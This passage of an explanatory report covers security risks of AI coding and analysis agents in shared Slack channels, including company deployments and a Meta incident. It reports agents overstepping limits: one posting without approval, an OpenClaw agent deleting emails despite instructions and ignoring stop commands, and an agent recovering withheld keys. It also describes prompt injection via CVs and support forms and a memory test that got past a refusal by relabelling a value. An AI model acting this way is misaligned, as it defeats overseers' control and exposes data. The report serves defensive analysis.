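# Security risks of internal AI coding and analysis agents in shared workplace channels

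## What are internal coding and analysis agents, and what changes when they join a shared channel?

An internal AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that a company's staff use on the company's own code, data and systems. Coding agents read and edit a codebase, run tests and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that other engineers review before merging. Analysis agents query a data warehouse, the central database of a company's business records, and turn the results into an answer or a chart. One product often does both jobs.

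Many engineers run such an agent privately on a laptop. Companies now also put agents into workplace chat tools. Shopify built River, which works only in public channels of the company's Slack, and Anthropic sells Claude Tag, which staff summon by typing its name in a Slack message.

Moving an agent from a laptop to a shared channel matters for security because many people can write to the channel and read it. On a laptop, the person who types the request also reads the answer. In a channel, one colleague may make a request and another may redirect the work halfway through, while the agent draws on messages someone else wrote last month. Everyone in the channel sees the result, and some channels include people from other companies.

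### The loop and the context

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds a surrounding program, called a harness, that turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, though the typical number is lower. Shopify reports a median of 50 per session for River.

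Everything in that growing prompt is the agent's context. In Codex, it begins with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of what the agent may do on the machine. The user's message comes next, then the output of every tool call. When the user writes again, the prompt also includes the earlier conversation. An agent in a chat workspace has channel messages in its context too. The model picks each next step using only this context and what it retains from training.

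Each item in a Codex prompt carries a role label, and the roles have an order of priority, with the system's instructions above the user's. These labels only loosely separate instructions from other material, because a model takes in the entire prompt as one sequence of tokens (short chunks of text) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process inherently separates an instruction from a piece of data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

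This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the agent treats the text as an instruction. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the applicant never had access to the system and only wrote text that it would later process.

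David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into, say, a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can accept a value in a form that it will never execute. Prompts have no equivalent protection. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train models to give it less weight, and David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not as a hard boundary. The survey lists stronger separation of instructions from data as a research direction, with several designs to try, while David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

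### What the agent can reach

The harm a misled agent can do depends on what it can access. A connector is a configured link between the agent and another system, such as the code-hosting service GitHub or a data warehouse. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to a model.

The agent needs an account to get into those systems. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. When Claude Tag works in a channel, it uses service accounts that an administrator has set up, so the warehouse's log shows the agent's account instead of the name of the engineer who asked.

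The agent runs code in a sandbox, an isolated and disposable computer environment. A destructive command can ruin the sandbox without affecting the company's machines. This isolation does not automatically cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the agent's built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

Exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", according to the US government definition repeated in OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025). It does not require a break-in. If an agent posts salary figures where a contractor can read them, private data has reached someone who is not entitled to it, even if nobody intended it.

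A confused deputy is a program with more access than its user, who can get it to use that access on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to the billing file, but ordinary users did not. Users could, however, choose the name of the file that received the compiler's debugging notes. According to the lecture notes *25 Confused Deputy*, a user gave the billing file's name, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

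An agent with a service account is in the same position as that compiler. David C thinks the agent's position is worse, because programmers can fix such a compiler, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and its owners can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage.

### Who reads and who writes in a channel

Most public evidence on agents in shared channels concerns Slack, so Slack's rules are the natural reference case. There is less on Microsoft Teams and on forums that companies build themselves.

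Any member of a company's Slack workspace can find a public channel, join it and search its messages. People can join a private channel only if an existing member adds them, and only members can find its messages in a search. Direct messages are between two people or in a small group, which Slack limits to nine people.

Companies can also admit guests, such as contractors or clients, to only some of their channels. In Slack, guests can see the message and file history of any channel they can enter, so a contractor who arrives in June can read what an agent posted in March. Administrators control most guest access, but ordinary members can add guests with multi-channel accounts to additional private channels.

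Slack Connect goes further by letting up to 250 separate companies share one channel. According to Slack, everyone in the channel can see what apps and bots post there, even when only one of the companies can use the app. Each company also chooses its own settings, so the same channel can be private at one company and public at another, according to Slack's developer documentation. A team may therefore think that only a dozen people they know can see a conversation, when any employee of the partner company can join. If the companies later disconnect the channel, each keeps access to the earlier messages. Slack tells developers that an app with access to sensitive internal data must ask for confirmation before sharing it with an outside partner, but developers have to build that step themselves.

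The owner of an in-house forum sets its rules. Usually, an employee posts a question, colleagues reply below it, and much of the staff can read the exchange long afterwards.

### An ordinary request, step by step

Suppose an engineer writes in a team's public channel that a test of the checkout page has been failing since the morning, and tags the agent to ask why. The steps below follow the sequence Anthropic documents for Claude Tag. This is the vendor's account of how its product should behave, and other products differ in the details.

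1. The tag starts a session in a thread under the engineer's message. The agent reads the thread and the channel's history, and it can search the workspace's public channels for earlier mentions of the test.
2. A sandbox starts up for this thread alone, and the agent copies the code repository into it.
3. The agent runs the failing test. The error output joins the context, alongside the messages from the channel.
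4. The error points to the payment service, whose log sits outside the sandbox. The agent's query has to cross a proxy, a checkpoint on the network that compares the destination with the administrator's rules. If the rules allow the query, the proxy attaches the service account's credential. Anthropic built it this way so that neither the model nor the sandbox ever holds the key.
5. A colleague who had no part in the original request replies in the thread. The team changed a payment setting last night, the colleague writes, so please check that as well. The agent folds this into the work without needing a new tag.
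6. The agent posts its explanation in the thread, perhaps with a link to a draft pull request. The sandbox goes away a few minutes later. The thread stays, and so does a transcript, on Anthropic's side, of what the agent read and wrote.

Nobody in this story did anything unusual, and nothing went wrong. But the agent used the channel in three separate ways: it read messages as background, took instructions from two people, and posted where others would read.

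### Reading

Whatever the agent reads enters its context, so the main risk from reading is prompt injection. A more ordinary risk is that an old message about how to run the test is out of date. Both risks extend beyond the channel, because the repository and the log also contain text that other people wrote.

More people can usually put text in front of an agent than have permission to ask it for anything. In Claude Tag, an administrator can restrict which members may use the agent, but Anthropic says an excluded member's replies in a colleague's thread still reach it, marked as coming from someone who cannot use it. If a company allows the agent to work where guests are present, guest messages that don't tag it and are outside the threads it has joined reach it "only as context, not as requests".

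Ordinary software can enforce part of that distinction, for example by refusing to start a session when an excluded person tags the agent. The rest depends on labeling text that the model still reads. If David C is right about how models process a prompt, the label makes the agent less likely to obey that text but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

### Taking instructions

Anyone in the channel can start a Claude Tag session or steer one already running, unless an administrator has narrowed the default. This creates a confused deputy risk, because what the agent can reach depends on the channel, not on the person asking. Anthropic presents channel-based access as an advantage, since the agent's abilities are predictable and the same for everyone in the channel. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the same design "authorization laundering" in an article that also appears on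 the site of Akto, a security vendor. Its example is a product manager who gets the agent to roll back a software deployment, which the manager could not do directly.

It can also be unclear what counts as an instruction, because agents do not always wait to be tagged. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* lets administrators and builders choose between an agent that replies only when someone mentions it and one that responds to "all relevant messages". Claude Tag may also answer an untagged message when the model judges a reply warranted. With those settings, a remark between two colleagues can start work that neither of them requested. Both products can also run on a schedule, so an agent can keep posting because of an instruction someone gave weeks ago, even though nobody is waiting for the posts.

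### Posting

Everyone in a channel can read the agent's answers, so an answer can disclose information to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose the engineer who asked about the failing test has access to the payment log. If the agent quotes a customer's details from the log, everyone in the channel receives them, including any members who aren't allowed to see the log. Anthropic's Claude Tag is off by default in channels that include guests. Even after an administrator enables it in such a channel, it will not search the wider workspace from there, because the results could include material that the guests cannot see in Slack.

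The other risk in posting is that colleagues believe the answer and act on it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a Meta employee followed advice an agent had posted without authorisation on an internal forum, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access sensitive data. This can happen without an outsider being involved or the agent itself leaking anything.

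A one-to-one direct message removes much of the risk from instructions and posting. Only the person asking reads the reply, and if they have linked a Claude account, Claude Tag works through their own accounts and permissions. Otherwise it falls back on its service accounts, and the confused deputy problem returns. The risk from reading remains in either case, because a private request about the failing test sends the agent to the same repository and log.

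## How do companies deploy these agents in secured development environments?

The companies that have described their agents in most detail rely largely on ordinary engineering to keep them safe. They run the agent's code on disposable machines, and several store the credentials for other systems in places the agent cannot read. The companies disagree about who should be able to watch the agent work.

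### An agent for public channels only

Shopify's River does not accept direct messages. It politely declines them and suggests that the employee start a public channel instead, according to *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), an internal post by chief executive Tobi Lütke. Anyone at the company can then search or join the conversation. More than 100 people follow the channel where Lütke works with River.

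In one 30-day period in spring 2026, Shopify counted 59,918 River sessions in 5,170 Slack channels, with a median length of 19 minutes. Over the same period, it merged 3,536 pull requests that River had co-authored, about one in eight of all pull requests merged at the company. Sessions outnumbered these pull requests by about 17 to one. Some of the difference will be failed attempts, but staff also ask River to query the data warehouse or look at records from live systems, which doesn't produce a pull request.

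River's sessions touched the work of more than 7,000 people at Shopify, which has about 7,600 employees. The usage figures come from a database table that River itself fills in at every session. *Inside Shopify's software factory*, a digest by Port, which sells software to engineering teams, points out that nobody outside Shopify has audited the figures and that Shopify has not defined "coauthored".

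Lütke keeps River in the open to promote learning. He became a programmer as an apprentice sitting near good programmers, and he argues that when someone uses an agent in private, only that person learns anything. His main evidence is River's merge rate, which rose from 36% to 77% over two months without a change of model. Lütke credits colleagues who watched where River got stuck and wrote down the information it lacked. His explanation is plausible, but Shopify had no private version of River for comparison.

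He does not list security among his reasons for the rule. A hundred onlookers may catch a bad answer, but they can also all read whatever River has pulled from the warehouse, so every conversation carries a disclosure risk that a direct message would remove.

Shopify also mines the transcripts for useful patterns and puts them into River's prompts, default settings and "skills", which are written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. One person's fix for a flaky test can then help someone else in a later thread. A mistake or a planted instruction could spread the same way, and Shopify does not say how it screens the transcripts first.

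### Separating the record, the loop and the code

River runs on Aquifer, an internal platform. Shopify split the agent into three parts so that any process or machine can fail without the conversation being lost.

The session is a log of everything that has happened so far. Aquifer keeps it in a database and only adds to it. The harness runs the agent's loop, working from that log. The sandbox holds a copy of the code, and commands and tests run there.

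When someone replies in a River thread, Aquifer starts a short-lived process with the harness inside it. The harness reads the log and picks up where the work stopped. If the replies stop, the process exits, and the next reply may start a new one on a different machine.

Shopify built the separate log for durability, but it should also help with security, since a command that goes wrong in the sandbox cannot directly rewrite the history. Keeping the harness outside the sandbox protects the loop in a similar way. If the agent runs a command that deletes every file it can reach, it destroys a disposable copy of the code and the loop keeps running. All of the model's decisions also pass through one place, where staff can observe them.

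Running the agent's loop outside the sandbox also has practical benefits. Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaffer run LiteLLM, a small company that makes software for managing access to AI models and offers its own agent platform. In *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, they write that their first agent ran entirely inside its sandbox, a layout they took from the payments company Ramp. Every question in Slack had to wait for a new sandbox to start, even when answering it took only a few tool calls. They then moved the loop into a permanent process that has no command line or file system and can reach the sandbox only through two tools. This made replies faster and reduced the cost of each session.

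Aquifer also runs agents other than River, each with its own prompt, skills and sandbox policy, so their protections vary. An agent that reviews pull requests often works with no person involved, and the session log is optional for batch jobs. Shopify has not published River's sandbox policy.

### Keeping the keys out of the sandbox

An agent that queries a data warehouse or pushes code needs a credential, usually a secret key that proves its identity to the other system. If the key is stored in the sandbox, the agent can read it and may include it in a message. This happened at LiteLLM, whose agent kept leaking keys into code commits and Slack messages. Dholakia and Jaffer mention no attacker in their account of the leaks.

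LiteLLM first tried to keep the real keys from the agent by putting placeholders in the sandbox and having a proxy swap in the keys as requests went out. The agent still recovered them because the proxy did not check where it was sending them. LiteLLM then tied each key to a single host, so the proxy adds it only to requests bound for that host.

Shopify lists a credentials proxy as part of Aquifer but does not explain how it works. Anthropic has published much more about the proxy in Claude Tag, which is still in public beta. Anthropic announced the product on 23 June in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) and said at the launch that its internal version was producing 65% of its product team's code.

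When someone tags Claude in a channel, for example to ask for a chart of last week's signups, the request starts a session in that thread with the connections and skills an administrator has given the channel. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, changes to these settings apply only to new threads, so existing threads keep a connection even after an administrator removes it from the channel.

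The thread's sandbox runs on Anthropic's servers, outside the company's network, and holds no keys. It does not load connector settings saved in the code repository, so people cannot use them to add connections without an administrator.

The agent's query to the data warehouse must pass through the same proxy as in the failing-test example, which Anthropic calls Agent Proxy. If the destination matches one of the channel's connections, the proxy fetches the key from a separate store. It sends the key only to the hosts that the administrator named for that connection, the check that LiteLLM's first proxy lacked. An administrator can limit the key further, for instance to read-only requests. For some systems, a company can now replace the stored key with an identity token that expires after 10 minutes.

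Agent Proxy carries only web traffic, so an agent in a channel cannot reach a database that accepts connections only in its own protocol, even if the administrator has allowed the host. Code goes through a separate proxy built for GitHub. Describing Claude Code on the web, which runs on the same engine as Claude Tag, Anthropic says this kind of proxy checks the repository and branch before adding the real token. The proxy should therefore block a push to the wrong branch, regardless of the model's output.

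The figures come back to the sandbox, and the agent posts the chart in the thread with a link to the session record. Anyone in the channel can open that record and see every tool call, so they may learn more than the chart shows. Any file that the agent has not posted or pushed is deleted with the sandbox.

These measures protect the key better than they protect the data, because the data still enters the agent's context and a misled agent can still send any query the key permits.

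Blocking an agent's access to one system also does not hide information that people have copied into another. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked for every customer request for a new feature. The agent had no direct access to the company's product-feedback hub, so it found items from the hub through references to them in Slack. Todorova presents this as a success, and it did help the employee, but if an administrator had closed off the hub to protect its contents, the same search would have exposed some of them.

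### Keeping real customer data out of reach

Stripe, the payments company, focuses mainly on limiting what its coding agents, which it calls minions, can access. Stripe's *Minions* explains that an engineer usually starts one by tagging an app in the Slack thread where colleagues are discussing a change. The minion then works without further help until it has prepared a pull request. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week, which people review but which contain no human-written code.

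Each minion works in a "devbox", the same type of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers use. Stripe keeps a pool of devboxes ready so a new one is available within 10 seconds. Devboxes run in the company's testing environment and cannot access real user data, the services that handle live payments, or arbitrary outside hosts. Stripe lets minions run commands without asking for confirmation, reasoning that a mistake can damage only one devbox.

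Stripe built devboxes for its engineers well before it had coding agents. Shopify similarly says that most of the changes that made its codebase workable for agents were ones its engineers already wanted.

Stripe also uses ordinary code instead of the model for some steps, such as running the automatic style checks and pushing the finished changes. If the tests fail, the minion gets one more try, and after a second failed run the work goes back to the engineer. Stripe designed it this way mainly to save money and avoid errors, but it also means that the model cannot skip a check.

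Minions can also act outside the devbox by calling tools on an internal server, which offers nearly 500 tools for Stripe's own systems and outside services. As with Codex, tools that run outside the sandbox need their own limits. Minions get a small selection by default, which engineers can extend, and Stripe says a separate control framework prevents destructive uses. Stripe does not explain how the framework decides which uses are destructive.

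This design is weaker at controlling what the agent reads. A minion takes in the whole Slack thread and any links in it, and Stripe's software fetches the links that look relevant before the model starts. An instruction planted in one of those pages would reach an agent that nobody has to supervise. The devbox would limit the damage, but a reviewer would still have to notice anything odd in the resulting code.

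Ramp's coding agent, Inspect, runs in sandboxed virtual machines and can use the same databases, monitoring tools and test systems as a human engineer, according to InfoQ (2026). This access is meant to let Inspect check its own changes properly. Inspect produced about 30% of the merged pull requests in Ramp's main repositories soon after its launch, and Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* puts the share at about 75% by May 2026.

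Ramp withholds some data from its agents. Port reports that Inspect queries a read-only copy of the production database with sensitive details removed. A separate analysis agent that Ramp runs in Slack has no access to personally identifiable information. Staff asked that agent 1,476 questions in its first four weeks.

### An agent that needs the real data

An analysis agent usually needs real data, while a coding agent can often work with test data. If a finance team wants last quarter's revenue, the agent has to query the actual figures.

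OpenAI has deployed an in-house data agent across the company. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 600 petabytes of data, where finding the right table can take up much of an analyst's time. Staff can ask the agent questions in Slack, on a web page, in their coding tools or in the company's internal version of ChatGPT. The agent finds the relevant tables, writes and runs the queries, and returns an answer or a full report.

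The number of people who use it is less clear. Xu and colleagues report more than 3,500 internal users, and Emma Tang, who runs data infrastructure at OpenAI, told VentureBeat that more than 4,000 of about 5,000 employees use her team's data tools. Both figures cover other tools as well as the agent. VentureBeat reports that thousands of employees use the agent every day. By September 2026, OpenAI had turned the idea into a product. *Now everyone can put data to work* (OpenAI, 2026) says that nearly all of the company's product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing organisation use data agents in ChatGPT Work.

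Tang approvingly described the safeguards to VentureBeat as "dumb guardrails". The agent uses the personal access token of whoever is asking, so it can query only the tables that person could already open. It can write only to a temporary test area, which OpenAI wipes periodically and users cannot share. It never appears in public channels, only in private ones or in a user's own interface, which is the reverse of Shopify's rule.

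Most of the checks on the agent's work are meant to catch wrong answers. During a task, for example, if a query returns no rows, the agent looks for a faulty join or filter and tries again. The model also tended to choose a table too quickly and start its analysis, so the team now prompts it to compare more sources first. At the end of a task, the model rates its own work. Tang finds these ratings fairly accurate, though they come from the same model that may have made the mistake.

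OpenAI also tests the agent on questions its staff wrote about important metrics, each paired with a database query that gives the correct result. The test runs the agent's query and compares both the query and its result with the prepared version. A model does the final grading, because two queries can look different and both be right. The tests run continuously during development and help catch a drop in quality after release. For everyday questions, which have no prepared answer, the agent lists its assumptions and links to the underlying results so that the user can check them.

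None of these checks covers who sees the answer. A correct revenue figure would pass them all, even if the agent posted it in a private channel where half the members weren't allowed to see it.

When a user corrects the agent, it also offers to save the correction in its memory, either for that user or for everyone. A wrong correction saved for everyone could skew colleagues' results for some time, a concern similar to the one about River's transcripts. Users can edit saved corrections, but Xu and colleagues do not mention anyone else approving them.

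### How the designs compare

| Agent | Owner | Where staff reach it | Where it works | Keys to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | Shopify | Public Slack channels only | Disposable sandbox, with the loop outside it | A credentials proxy, not explained |
| Data agent | OpenAI | Private Slack channels, web, coding tools, internal ChatGPT | The live data warehouse, with writing limited to a temporary area | The asker's own access token |
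| Claude Tag | Anthropic | Slack channels and direct messages | Disposable sandbox on Anthropic's servers | In channels, a proxy adds service-account keys |
| Minions | Stripe | Slack, web, command line, other internal tools | Devbox in the testing environment | Not described |

The coding agents all work on disposable machines, and their owners expect a person to review the pull request before the code goes live. Answers, such as charts and explanations, get less protection because they usually go straight into the channel. As an exception, Claude Tag can hold a result for approval when it has used someone's personal accounts.

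Shopify and OpenAI differ most on who should see the agent's work. Shopify wants everyone to see it, while OpenAI keeps its data agent out of public view. This is partly because the agents do different jobs, but Shopify's agent, River, also queries a data warehouse. Shopify does not say which tables River can read, or whether it withholds any given that all staff can see every answer. OpenAI does not say what its agent does when members of a private channel have different access rights.

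In these accounts, the companies also disclose very little about failure. Shopify, OpenAI, Anthropic and Stripe report how much work their agents do, but not how often an agent has posted data to the wrong people or followed an instruction planted in a message, and none includes an outside test of its design. Only LiteLLM, by far the smallest of these companies, describes its own agent leaking secrets into Slack.

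## What happens when an agent posts something wrong where colleagues will act on it?

In the March 2026 Meta incident, an employee followed an agent's wrong advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues. No report mentions an attacker, and the agent itself didn't change any of the systems.

### The Meta incident

The Information first reported the incident after seeing an incident report and other internal communications. A Meta employee posted a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer had an in-house agent analyse it. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the agent ran "within a secure development environment" and compared it to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on their own. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen the answer, but the agent posted it publicly on the forum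 without the engineer's approval.

Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the agent's advice. The advice was wrong, and following it set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to sensitive systems they weren't authorized to use. Most accounts say the exposure lasted almost two hours, but ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted more than two. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The company said that "no user data was mishandled", and a source cited by Engadget knew of no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

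Several headlines called the agent "rogue". The word is fair in that the agent posted without approval, but it also suggests that the agent defied its owners, which the public evidence doesn't show. Meta has not said whether anyone had told the agent to keep its answer private. An OpenClaw agent came closer to that description a month earlier. The Decoder reports that it deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, despite clear instructions not to, and ignored her commands to stop.

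Meta places most of the responsibility on the person who followed the advice. Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The reply had a disclaimer in its footer, and the employee's response in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton said the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". A human could have posted the same bad advice, although The Verge points out that a human might have tested it further before sharing it.

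Clayton is probably right that another check would have prevented the exposure. But Meta's account doesn't count the agent's posting as an action. Posting to a forum is a tool call like any other, and here it was the step nobody had approved. If the agent had sent the answer only to the engineer who requested it, the engineer could at least have read it before anyone relied on it.

Meta has not published the advice, the change that the employee made or the agent's settings, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent bypassed a requirement to get permission before posting or was configured to post without it. According to The Verge, it is also unclear whether the engineer had intended to share the answer publicly. Engadget reports that Meta's internal report cited additional issues that contributed to the breach, but nobody has said what they were. One employee following one bad answer should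 not normally be enough to open sensitive systems for two hours, so some other safeguard may have failed or been missing.

### Why posting is a privilege

Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells an AI safety platform, told ITPro that the agent could do this damage without special permissions because a person believed what it wrote. His observation holds up, since the employee who acted on the agent's wrong advice already had the access needed to make the change.

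At Meta, an agent gave a person a reason to misuse their own access, which is close to the reverse of the confused deputy problem. Restricting the agent's accounts does little to prevent this, because the person makes the change using their own account.

An agent that can post may affect anything its readers can change, if one of them believes what it posts. Suppose the agent investigating the failing checkout test can read the payment service's log but cannot change the service. It wrongly concludes that an access rule is causing the failure and recommends removing the rule. An engineer with administrator rights removes it. The sandbox, the proxy and the read-only key have all worked as designed, and the service's log shows an ordinary change by an authorised employee.

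A public-only rule like River's gives more colleagues a chance to catch a mistake, but also puts the mistake in front of more people who could act on it. Whether someone catches it before anyone acts on it depends on who is reading and how urgent the problem looks. Requiring approval before posting would mean one person reads the answer first, which helps only if that person checks it properly.

### How well do people check AI advice?

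Meta's defence assumes that employees will check what an agent tells them, but many don't always do so. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. Their survey, run with the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Desmarais (2025). The 66% figure doesn't show how often employees did this or how much was at stake.

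Even programmers, whose job includes reviewing code, don't always check AI suggestions carefully. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) includes a survey of developers who use AI tools that suggest their next edit as they type. Only 28.6% said they always review the suggested code thoroughly, and 32.0% said they skim it or rarely scrutinise it.

What these developers check for is more worrying than how often they check. When reviewing a suggestion, 57.2% prioritize whether its logic works, while 12.3% explicitly check its security. Bad advice can therefore work and still be insecure. If an agent's fix removes an error message by giving everyone access to a database, the person who wanted the error gone will see that the fix worked. Suggestions in a code editor are smaller than most forum answers, so the percentages may not apply to forum answers, but people probably still check whether an answer works more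 often than whether it is safe.

People who do stop to judge the advice may still get it wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, the advice was incorrect in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode incorrect advice about 39% of the time and correct advice about 28% of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed the bad advice in roughly three cases out of five.

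The experiment also varied how much the interface showed participants about the advice. Participants accepted 67.8% of correct advice in the first condition and 77.4% in the fourth, which had a richer interface. But they also overrode less of the incorrect advice, 35.4% instead of 43.8%. The richer interface made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. This was not a workplace study, and an engineer judging advice about a familiar system could do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a longer explanation under an agent's answer will make colleagues more critical of it.

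A label saying that an AI wrote the post has a similar weakness, because it gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't help them find the error. According to Meta, the employee in its incident knew that the answer came from a bot and followed it anyway.

### Replies that nobody asked for

At Meta, an engineer had at least asked for the analysis. Some workplace agents also answer messages not addressed to them, so no particular person is waiting for the answer or expecting to check it.

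Until August 2026, Claude Tag used a small classifier that looked at each new message in isolation and decided whether Claude should respond. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes the replacement, in which Claude itself reads across the channel and uses its memory and standing instructions. It can then reply directly, start a longer investigation in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or stay silent.

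In Anthropic's example, two engineers are chasing the same bug. One posts a theory and the other posts some evidence, and neither asks Claude for anything. Claude connects the two messages, opens a thread and begins investigating. This could save the engineers hours, but it could also give them a confident explanation that each assumes the other has checked.

Anthropic says the change made Claude "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond. It grades those decisions on criteria including how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is and whether a person would be better placed to answer. These criteria are sensible, but the 30% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the company doesn't report how many unprompted replies are wrong.

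Anthropic's guidance is inconsistent about whether this behaviour is on from the start. Its current administrator documentation says a channel's "Respond automatically" setting is on by default, but *Best practices for using @Claude* says Claude responds when someone tags it and doesn't act on its own unless told to. An administrator who had read only the best-practices page could have an agent volunteering answers across the company without planning for it. Any channel member can turn the automatic replies off.

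Other vendors have made different choices. Agno's *Control Slack bot engagement with mention-only replies by default* (2025) announced that the company's Slack agents, which had answered every message, would reply only when someone mentioned them. Agno said the change would reduce noise and give operators more control. Guru, which sells an agent that answers staff questions, lets administrators choose whether the agent responds to all messages in a channel or only to mentions.

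The best-practices guide also gives a reason for letting Claude answer everything in a busy feedback channel: "a wrong answer gets corrected and a missed question doesn't." That risk is reasonable in a channel where people discuss product ideas, but not in one where colleagues ask how to change live systems, because someone may act on a wrong answer before it is corrected, as happened at Meta. Elsewhere, Anthropic's guide does advise users to read carefully anything that changes a system.

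To get a better answer from Claude Tag after a wrong one, Anthropic says, someone has to mention Claude again and explain what was wrong. Some replies have a thumbs-down button, but pressing it makes Claude stop posting in that thread without correcting the answer. A colleague who only presses the button may leave the bad advice there for the next reader.

Corrections can also fail to reach Claude when it posts across channels. A member can ask Claude in one channel to post a message in another public channel, where it appears with a line naming the person it was sent on behalf of. That line shows readers where the message came from, but it may also suggest that the named colleague vouched for the contents. Replies under the message don't reach the session that produced it, according to Anthropic. Someone who spots a mistake has to follow the link back to the original thread and report it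 there.

### False facts in shared memory

Most wrong answers stop doing harm once people forget them, but an agent with a memory can bring them up again. Claude Tag saves notes when someone tells it to remember something, and it also saves facts on its own, such as decisions made in a channel.

In July 2026, Pluto Security, which sells security software for workplaces that use AI, tested this memory in a Slack workspace it controlled. The testers had Claude save a harmless test fact in one public channel. A different user, who had never joined that channel, then asked about the fact in another public channel. Claude repeated it word for word and linked to the original message.

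Later, the testers asked an open-ended question that didn't mention the fact, and Claude volunteered it. Claude also said that other people had recently asked about the same thing, which revealed a little about what colleagues had been doing.

Some of the protections worked. When the testers saved the same fact from a private channel, it did not appear in a public one. Claude also refused to save a value they described as an access code and warned them that the team shared its memory. However, it saved the value after they described it as not sensitive.

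Repeating the test fact leaked little, because any full member of the workspace could have found the original message by searching the public channel. The greater danger is that people will believe something false. Pluto Security argues that a plausible but untrue "operational fact" would reach later users as if it were authoritative. This inference is reasonable, but the firm tested only part of it. Its testers showed that Claude would store a fact and repeat it elsewhere. They did not report planting a false procedure to see whether a colleague would follow it, or whether Claude would notice that the company's written instructions contradicted it. They also did not say how many times they ran the memory tests, so the results show that Claude can repeat a stored fact elsewhere, but not how often it does.

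Shared memory can mislead people even when the saved information is true. Suppose one team correctly tells Claude that its test database can be reset at any time. Another team, whose test database holds a month of work, then asks whether resetting is safe and gets the first team's answer. Pluto Security found that Claude made this kind of mix-up easier by describing a saved note as available to future threads "in this channel" when people could retrieve it across the whole workspace. The link to the original message would help a careful reader notice that the answer was about another team's database.

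The sharing was by design. A July version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explained that memory from public channels was automatically available across the workspace. Anthropic has since narrowed this sharing. According to its current documentation, each channel has its own notes, and Claude keeps separate workspace notes for things that apply everywhere, such as company-wide conventions. A note about one team's database should now stay in that team's channel, so Pluto Security's cross-channel result may no longer hold for such facts.

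Workspace notes still pose the original risk. Claude can add to them from any public channel, and it reads them in every channel, including private ones. Anthropic doesn't describe any step where a person approves a note before it reaches other teams. If Claude records one team's habit as a company-wide convention, the mistake spreads as widely as it did in July.

Once someone notices a bad note, anyone in the channel can ask Claude what it remembers there and tell it to correct or forget the entry. An Owner, the most senior type of administrator, can edit or delete the notes directly. Teams can also write channel instructions, which Anthropic says outrank memory, so important procedures are safer there. Deleting the Slack message that contained the error is not a reliable fix, because Claude isn't notified when someone deletes a reply and keeps the version it has already read.

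Anthropic also suggests having Claude review a channel's notes every week and drop those that no longer apply. This should work well for a note about a repository that no longer exists, since the agent can check whether the repository is there. It will work less well for a false note if nothing the agent can access contradicts it.

People from outside the company can sometimes change these notes too. If an administrator has allowed Claude Tag in a channel with guests and limited its access to that channel, the guests can ask Claude to read or change the channel's notes, but not the workspace's. An employee who later asks the agent how the team does something could therefore get an answer that a contractor wrote.

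## How can text in a channel or ticket redirect an agent, and how often does it work?

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text to redirect the agent, whereas no report of the Meta incident mentions an attacker. In published tests, planted text has worked from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, how the harness presents the text, and how many tries the attacker gets.

### How planted text becomes an action

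Suppose a shopper fills in the support form of the company whose checkout test was failing. An integration copies the form into the team's bug channel, where an engineer tags the agent below it and asks it to find the cause. The agent reads the shopper's words along with the engineer's request, so any sentence in the form addressed to the agent can also influence what it does next.

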